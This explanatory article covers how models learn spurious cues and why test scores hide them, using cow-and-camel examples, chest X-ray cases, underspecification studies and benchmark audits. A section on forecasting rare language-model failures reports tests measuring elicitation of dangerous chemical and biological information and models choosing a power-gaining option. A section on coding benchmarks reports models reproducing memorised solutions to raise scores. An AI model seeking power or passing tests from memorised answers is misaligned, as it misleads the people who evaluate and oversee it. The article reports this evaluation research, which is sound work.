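The strength of the cue also affects the first step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious cue to dominate in a similar linear model: βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and valid cues, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious cue matches the label. The condition compares the first push on each weight. In the cow example, the push is 0.8 for the background and 1 for shape, so the background does not dominate.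 If the background signal were twice as strong, its push would be 1.6 and it would dominate. In experiments with artificial data, the model's behaviour changed at this boundary.

**Geometric skew** does not go away with longer training. Many pairs of weights classify all the photographs correctly. On data like these, gradient descent gradually brings the weights to the same proportions as in the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that keeps m at least 1 on every training example. For the 100 photographs, the max-margin classifier has a = 1 and b = 0, so it ignores the background.

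Real photographs vary in difficulty, however. Suppose a few of the cows on grass are partly hidden and have a shape value of only 0.2, and a few of the camels on sand have a shape value of −0.2. The small groups of exceptions happen to contain no such pictures. Shape is still always right, but a model that uses only shape now needs a = 5 for the hard pictures to score 1, which makes the sum of squares 25. If the model also uses the background, a = 1.67 and b = 0.67 are enough. A partly hidden cow on grass then scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, and a clearly visible cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. The sum of squares falls to 3.2, so the max-margin classifier uses the background.

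This model classifies every training photograph correctly. But a partly hidden cow on sand scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the model classifies it as a camel, even though its shape alone was enough to identify it. The training data contained no photograph of this kind, so the mistake doesn't add to the training error, and more training on the same data would not correct it.

Nagarajan and colleagues show that a model relies more on the spurious cue when there is a larger gap between the weights needed to classify all the data by the valid cue and those needed for the exceptions alone. In the example, these weights are 5 and 1. By their theorem, b lies between about 0.11 and 4, a wide range that includes 0.67. The gap arises because larger sets of examples need larger weights, as they found in two standard image collections. They suspect, but do not prove, that this is because larger sets contain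 more of the rare, hard examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear models on these easy tasks do not depend on the spurious cue if both skews are absent. The proof relies on strict conditions. For example, the valid cue must always be right, and the spurious cue can have only two values in training. The researchers expect other causes of failure in more complicated tasks.

### How few examples are enough

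A model can also learn a spurious association from a cue that rarely appears in its training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added artificial patterns to a few training pictures from one class, such as the handwritten zeros. Their three datasets contained 60,000 pictures of digits, 60,000 pictures of clothing, and 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. After training, they added the same pattern to test pictures and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than ten percentage points.

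When the pattern was random noise across the whole picture, that count rose significantly after only one to three training pictures were altered. Small patterns in one place generally had less effect. The networks' accuracy on unaltered test pictures hardly changed. On the digits, it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 per cent across all the models, including those trained on thousands of altered pictures.

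A higher probability does not always change the answer. Accuracy on test pictures with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered training pictures. Some of the loss came from strong noise itself, which also made networks trained without altered pictures less accurate.

Yang and colleagues also tested natural cues, using 55,838 photographs labelled with both an object and a setting, such as autumn or water. They removed every training photograph with a particular setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs made the network significantly more likely to predict that object in other photographs with the same setting.

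Only ten photographs in the collection had that setting, and all ten had the same label. The setting therefore predicted the label perfectly wherever it appeared, and none of the thousands of other photographs was a counterexample. This probably explains why so few were enough for the model to learn the association. It also means that counting the examples without a cue is a poor way to tell whether a model has learned to depend on it.

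### Whether more data helps

More data from the same source often contain the same association. A set of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, instead of 100, would have 900 typical ones and 100 exceptions, and the first push on the background's weight would still be 0.8. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that much larger datasets still contain many shortcuts.

More data can help if it includes enough exceptions to make a better rule worthwhile, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus the extra bits needed for each label because the rule's predictions are imperfect. The first part is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples.

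Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on background takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per photograph, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 extra. The background rule uses fewer bits in total for up to 4,500 photographs, and the shape rule uses fewer after that. But there may be a third rule that identifies the source of each photograph and uses everything known about that source. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe and needs no extra bits per photograph, its total falls below the shape rule's after 90,000 photographs. It would then give the best results on photographs from the same sources but might fail on those from a new one. In this example, only a dataset of between 4,500 and 90,000 photographs would lead to the shape rule, which works everywhere.

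Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with two spurious cues: colour, which was easy to learn, and a set of small watermarks, which a network had to memorise. They report that as the data increased, the networks adopted rules in the sequence the theory predicts. This supports both halves of the argument, but the researchers designed the cues to be simple or complex, and the limits are much harder to identify in an ordinary dataset.

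A learning algorithm adopts the shape rule only if it predicts the training labels better than the background rule does. If every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, both rules predict every label correctly, and the background rule remains easier to learn however many photographs there are. The theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar covers a case close to this. Adding a few thousand photographs of cows on sand would help the algorithm learn the shape rule more than adding a million more of cows on grass.

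### Whether larger models help

The evidence on model size is mixed. Sagawa and colleagues enlarged models trained on two image tasks. One was to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few of the blonde people were men. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset in which few of the waterbirds were on land backgrounds. The researchers weighted the training examples so that each combination of label and spurious feature counted equally.

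Larger models were more accurate on average but made more errors on the worst group. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent, while networks large enough to fit every training example had errors above 60 per cent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for the best model that fit every example.

They attribute this to memorisation. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, and because errors on them count heavily in training, it has to find a rule that covers them too. A large model can use the spurious cue for most examples and memorise the rest. One simulation had 3,000 examples, including 300 exceptions, and the valid cue was much noisier than the spurious one. Because of that noise, a model relying on the valid cue would have had to memorise more examples than one relying on the spurious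 cue. When the researchers removed the spurious cue or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group.

These results depend on the weighting. When the training objective was the ordinary average, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined the same objective more broadly, using several families of image and language models. Larger models did no worse on the worst group, and some did better. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18 per cent lower than an 18-layer one when both had been pre-trained, meaning first trained on other images. Without pre-training, size made little difference. On CelebA, size didn't help much even with pre-training.

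The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem. A larger model is more likely to lose the benefit of giving extra weight to the exceptions, but with ordinary training it does no worse than a smaller one, and it can do better if pre-trained. Neither study found that size alone removes the problem. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with more parameters do not always learn rare spurious associations more easily.

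*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a mechanism by which larger models can learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss. If recognising a cow on sand is such a task, a larger model might learn it. But the work did not test spurious cues, and a greater capacity to learn from rare examples could also help a model learn rare accidental associations.

The effect of model size probably depends on whether it makes the spurious cue or the real task easier to learn. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the harm from a spurious cue depends on how strongly it is associated with the label and how easily the model can learn the cue and the real task. The strength of the association is a property of the data, but ease of learning also depends on the model. For example, a model that processes images in greyscale cannot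 use a spurious colour. Pre-training may have made bird shapes easier for the larger networks to recognise, which would explain why size helped on Waterbirds, but Pham and colleagues left the role of pre-training to future work.

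## Why does a high test score not reveal the fault?

A test score does not show which cues a model used to reach its answers, so a model that relies on a spurious association can score as well as one that has learned the task, and sometimes better. Careful testing does not prevent this. IBM tested Watson on thousands of clues held out from training, and the results still predicted its performance in Final Jeopardy poorly.

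### Test cases from the same source

Developers usually make a held-out test set by setting aside a random part of a single pool of examples. The test set therefore resembles the training set. If 95 per cent of the happy recordings in the pool contain a cough, about 95 per cent of those in each set will too. Ferrer and colleagues warn that a model relying on such an association will do well on the test but dramatically worse on data without the association.

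A larger test set from the same pool does not help. The score on a random sample estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and 100,000 cases make that estimate more precise than 1,000 do. But the developer wants to know the model's accuracy on new inputs, and adding cases from the old pool does not bring the estimate closer to that.

Sometimes the training and test data also contain images of the same patients. An MRI scan consists of many pictures, or slices, of one patient, and neighbouring slices look almost alike. If a developer splits the slices at random, the model can do well in the test by recognising patients it has already seen. *More slices, less truth* reports that published models tested in this way usually have accuracies above 95 per cent, compared with 60 to 90 per cent for those tested on separate patients. This fault, called data leakage, differs from a spurious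 association, but it also goes unnoticed because it raises the score. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a model that made no errors on its test images. The researchers were suspicious of this result because the images had no patient identifiers, so they could not rule out that the same patients appeared in both the training and test data.

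Ferrer and colleagues recommend also testing on data from a different collection, such as data from a new hospital for a medical model. This reveals the fault only if the new data lacks the spurious association. If two clinics both record their patients in a consulting room and their healthy volunteers in a lecture hall, a model that recognises the type of room would score well at both.

### Averages and small groups

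Suppose that a spurious cue agrees with the label in 95 per cent of cases. One model relies on the cue and is right in 98 per cent of those cases, but in only 30 per cent of the others. A second model ignores the cue and is right 94 per cent of the time in both groups. On 1,000 test cases, they would be expected to get these numbers right:

| Model | Cue agrees (950 cases) | Cue disagrees (50 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
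|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the cue | 931 | 15 | 946 (94.6%) |
| Ignores the cue | 893 | 47 | 940 (94.0%) |

A developer who compares the averages will choose the model that relies on the cue. With 1,000 cases, its six extra right answers could easily be luck. If the same gap in accuracy held over 100,000 cases, it would be too large to be luck, and the developer would make the same choice with more confidence.

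If the cue agrees with the label as often in use as in the test, the first model will make fewer mistakes overall. But a small drop in agreement removes this advantage. When the cue agrees in a share q of cases, the first model's accuracy is 30 + 68q per cent, which is below the second model's 94 per cent once q is less than about 94.1 per cent. A drop in q from 95 to 94 per cent is therefore enough to make the second model better. If the cue agreed only half the time, the first model's accuracy would be 64 per cent. Its errors also fall mainly on one group, which may matter more than the total if that group consists of, say, the sickest patients.

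Fifty cases are more than enough to distinguish a model that gets 15 right from one that gets 47 right. The developer misses the difference because nobody has marked which cases those 50 are.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in X-rays. Hidden stratification means that a labelled class contains distinct unlabelled subgroups, so poor results on one of them can go unnoticed. The paper's main example is pneumothorax, in which air enters the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

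The researchers examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictions for pneumothorax were right 90 per cent of the time when there was a drain and 60 per cent when there wasn't.

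Drains appeared in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The score was less informative about untreated patients, even though an untreated pneumothorax can kill and finding one is the main reason to want such a network.

Later work supports the explanation that networks use the drain as a cue. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in two separate collections of X-rays, a model's confidence in a pneumothorax was consistently higher when the X-ray showed a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition. Testing on a second collection might therefore not have exposed the fault, because doctors in many hospitals treat the condition the same way.

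Hidden stratification can occur without a spurious cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures and missed about 12. Roughly seven of the missed fractures were cervical, meaning that they ran through the neck of the thigh bone. The network found only 91 per cent of the 81 cervical fractures, perhaps because it had seen few of them in training. It also did worse on fractures that were hard to see.

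Supervisors often compare subgroups, but usually by properties already in the records, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot reveal poor performance linked to an unrecorded property of the image. In a study of mammograms, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a miss. A report that broke the results down only by race and density would not have shown this higher risk. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks the makers of test sets to record the properties that define relevant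 subgroups. They can still overlook some of these properties, so researchers have built tools to search for them.

Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to choosing between current models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, covering seven findings with 432 positive and 432 negative cases each. MedGemma-4B was the most accurate overall, at 69.8 per cent, followed by Lingshu-7B at 62.0 per cent. Yet MedGemma found only 38 per cent of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu found 67 per cent.

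Finding more cases is not an advantage if a model simply flags more images, whether or not they are positive. Kale and Bajwa checked for this on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Lingshu found 86 per cent of the cases and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the negative images, while MedGemma found 47 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent. With equal weight given to positive and negative images, Lingshu was right 81 per cent of the time and MedGemma 71 per cent. A hospital that chose by overall accuracy would have got the weaker model for this condition. Two other models found none of the 432 pneumothoraces in the first collection, but their overall accuracy was barely above chance, which already indicated a problem.

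### Equal scores, different models

The example of the two models assumed that the sound one scores slightly lower. Often many models score the same, so the test can't be used to choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, while almost everyone can still catch the disease, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day.

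Suppose the early data show a rate of 0.2. This fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and β = 0.7 with D = 2, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The two versions do equally well on any test that uses the early data, but the first predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5 per cent. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would help to choose between them, but more case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help.

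To find out whether this also happens in large neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting parameters. The researchers then ran stress tests, each designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. One set used the ordinary ImageNet test pictures with heavy artificial damage. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varied among the 50 copies.

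| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the undamaged pictures. On the pixelated ones, their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which means the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about ten points apart. A copy's score on undamaged pictures barely predicted its score on damaged ones. All the copies did badly on heavy pixelation, so this experiment does not identify a safe one, but it does show that networks with nearly the same ordinary score had learned different things.

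The effect remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 versions of a larger network that had first been trained on about 300 million other images. The network was right on 86.2 per cent of the undamaged pictures, but pixelation increased the differences in accuracy between versions from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points.

They also measured how much models relied on gender. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well. For each profession, the researchers compared how similar a model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor to the same sentence about a man and to the same sentence about a woman. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some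 models and 0.7 for others, so models with similar scores differed greatly in how much they relied on gender.

In a medical experiment closer to ordinary use, ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more in AUC on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on each of the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the researchers found that the small sample was unlikely to explain the larger differences. The results for skin conditions were weaker because chance could account for most of the variation in accuracy between copies within some skin types.

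*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes these failures from ones in which the spurious cue improves the score, as it did in the table of 1,000 cases. When the cue improves the score, retraining should produce the same fault each time. If the retrained models disagree, the data did not determine which cue to use. The developer may then be able to get a model with the right cues without lowering average accuracy, but needs some other test to find it. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have since applied such tests, known as stress tests, in medical imaging, language and clinical prediction.

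Agreement between copies of a model is not evidence that the model is sound, because copies with the same bias would all make the same mistake. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks consistently relied on the simplest feature even when other features were equally accurate.

### Failures too rare for the test

Some failures are so uncommon that a test of reasonable size may not contain one. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of all inputs and that a developer tests it on n random ones. The chance that a single test shows no failure is 1 − p, so the chance that all n show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

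(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.15 per cent, which still allows up to 1,500 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

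A test set can easily miss a failure confined to a small subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 0.1 per cent of inputs and the model fails on half of it, the probability that a random input causes such a failure is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The chance of seeing no such failure in 2,000 random tests is 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. About 14 per cent of test sets of this size would contain no member of the subgroup at all.

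A tester would need about 6,000 random cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. That failure would also be hard to recognise, because a model with 94 per cent accuracy makes 120 errors in 2,000 tests, and an extra one would look like the rest unless it was unusually serious. But a developer who suspected this subgroup could test ten cases from it and have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

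The rule also assumes that the test inputs are independent, so 2,000 slices from 20 MRI scans do not count as 2,000 tests. It further assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, and that somebody will recognise a failure.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers cannot test a large language model on nearly as many requests as it will process after release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to estimate the risk of rare failures from a small sample, without waiting for one to occur (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

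A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single answer shows only whether it misbehaved that time. Jones and colleagues instead estimate a request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show a given behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the model's probability of producing a particular harmful text. Two requests that have never produced a bad answer may have probabilities of one in a million and one in a thousand, a difference that a list of passes would not show.

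The researchers then look at the highest probabilities in the sample and extend the trend. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a form for this trend under fairly general conditions. If p is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then

−ln(−ln p) = c + k ln n

where c and k are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In practice it means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is:

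| Number of requests (n) | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see no failure. The forecast is that a much larger number of requests would probably include some far more dangerous than any in the test. The total risk also depends on the many requests that each have a low probability of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that this risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce the behaviour.

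Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the researchers generated 100,000 requests, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared these with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent, which the summary for general readers also gives.

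The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. That is larger than these shares might suggest, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. This difference matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

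In a second experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain more power. The researchers varied the instructions and forecast the highest probability that any instructions would lead a model to choose that option. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a developer needs a forecast mainly when the test has not already produced the behaviour. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

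The method handles the problem of scale well, at least for increases of up to a thousandfold, the most that Jones and colleagues tested. It is less useful against a hidden failure mode, because the developer has to specify the behaviour in advance. Someone who had never thought of chest drains would not know which probability to measure. The researchers also assumed that the test requests came from the same distribution as the requests a model receives in use, but they note that attackers may change their requests and that people may start using a model for new purposes.

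A small subgroup is hard to detect even without such changes. If it makes up 0.1 per cent of requests, there is a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of it. The ten highest probabilities would then all come from other requests. If the subgroup fails for a different reason, their trend might not indicate a sudden rise. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases.

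Researchers have continued to develop these estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each request with the same kind of extrapolation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also tries to describe which kinds of request produce the worst behaviour. This is closer to finding a subgroup, but somebody must still first choose which behaviour to look for.

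### Errors in the test itself

The arguments so far assume that the test marks answers correctly. OpenAI's audits of two widely used programming tests show how unsafe that assumption can be. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic checks decide whether the change works. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

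OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that one OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

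The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, and the audit left out 362 problems. Choosing problems this way works well for finding checks that reject good solutions but poorly for finding checks that accept bad ones, because models would seldom fail those.

OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. The projects are public, so their code was probably in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its written reasoning included a memorized detail from the software's release notes. A memorized solution is a cue that works on the test but not on new problems, so it can raise the score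 without improving the model's ability to program.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public problems are broken. Software agents and a researcher counted 200 broken problems in one review, and experienced engineers counted 249 in another. The two reviews differed most over checks that covered too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the problems, compared with 4.1 per cent in the other review.

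The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the problems are broken, only 70 per cent are sound, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken problems. Some of those answers may still have been good, but the score does not show which.

Label errors in a test set are especially misleading when they correlate with the spurious cue. The pneumothorax labels in ChestX-ray14 come from radiology reports, and nobody checked them against every image. Kale and Bajwa note that some images labelled as pneumothorax were taken after treatment, when the air had gone but the drain was still in place. On these images, a model that detects drains scores higher than one that correctly finds no collapsed lung.

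## Which cases have been documented in medicine and image recognition?

Researchers have found models with good test scores that relied on accidental cues, including chest drains, a history of asthma, the hospital that took an X-ray, and a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph. Nearly all of these models came from research projects, so the cases are better evidence of how such faults arise and how people find them than of how much harm they cause.

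### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a large project on machine learning in medicine. One aim was to estimate each pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The team still considered the neural networks too risky to use on patients.

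The reason was a rule from another model, which was less accurate but consisted of rules that people could read. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana's account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and this care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that they also tend to seek help sooner.

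The labels therefore recorded who died after treatment, while the hospital wanted to know who would be in danger without it. A model that sent asthmatics home would take away the care that had made them look safe. The held-out test could not reveal this, because the asthmatics in it had received the same care, so a model would score better by giving them a low risk. Whether the association is spurious depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out that such a model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

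The researchers reasonably inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the logistic regression had learned it from the same data. In these accounts, nobody looked inside the networks to check. The researchers could simply change the logistic regression's weight on asthma. They also knew ways to correct the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive prompt care that made them look safe.

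Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that was both accurate and readable:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Because the model adds these terms together, a doctor can examine each curve separately. The model's AUC on held-out patients was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843.

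The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients in the last two groups, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognised the last two patterns, which suggests it was right to worry about what else the neural networks had learned. A doctor can delete or redraw the asthma curve, but the data do not contain the correct value. Measuring it would mean withholding care from asthmatics, and Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical.

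### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia would work at a hospital that had contributed no training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai but only 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

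A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is odd even without the Indiana result, because the network did worse on each hospital's images separately, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

AUC is the share of random pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one image without pneumonia, in which a model ranks the pneumonia image higher. In the pooled data, about 92 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the others came from NIH. A model that ignored the lungs and always ranked Mount Sinai images above NIH ones would be right whenever the pneumonia image was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH, which happens in 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74 per cent, of pairs. In another 25 per cent, both images are from the same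 hospital, and the model would get half of those right by guessing. Its AUC would therefore be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a model that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate.

To do this, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. The researchers trained a network for that task, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But the token was not necessary, because in a sample of NIH images, most individual regions of the picture were enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

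This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. All five had the same overall pneumonia rate but differed in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
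|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. As the difference between the rates grew, its internal score rose and its external score fell. The rise in the internal score is more certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The margins of error for the Indiana scores are so wide that even the ranges for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

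Pooling the hospitals' data did not clearly make the original network worse for patients in Indiana. Its AUC there was 0.815, higher than that of the networks trained only on NIH data (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai data (0.756). But anyone who relied on the AUC of 0.931 would have expected the network to perform better in Indiana than it did.

Training and using a network at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could correctly sort all 6,254 test images into portable X-rays taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked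 through the images.

Another cue is the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the patient from front to back or back to front. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore this difference. The network did better than a standard one on images from other hospitals, which suggests that the standard network had been relying on the beam's direction.

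### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had few images of infected patients. Many took these from one source and their images of uninfected patients from another. In Zech and colleagues' pooled data, sorting by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. If all the infected images came from one source and all the uninfected images from another, sorting by source would give a perfect AUC of 1.

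In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built COVID-19 detectors using the same approach as recently published ones. They used 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The detectors did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. The Spanish collection should have been safer to train on because its positive and negative images came from the same region. But detectors trained on it did well on their own test set and badly on the first collection.

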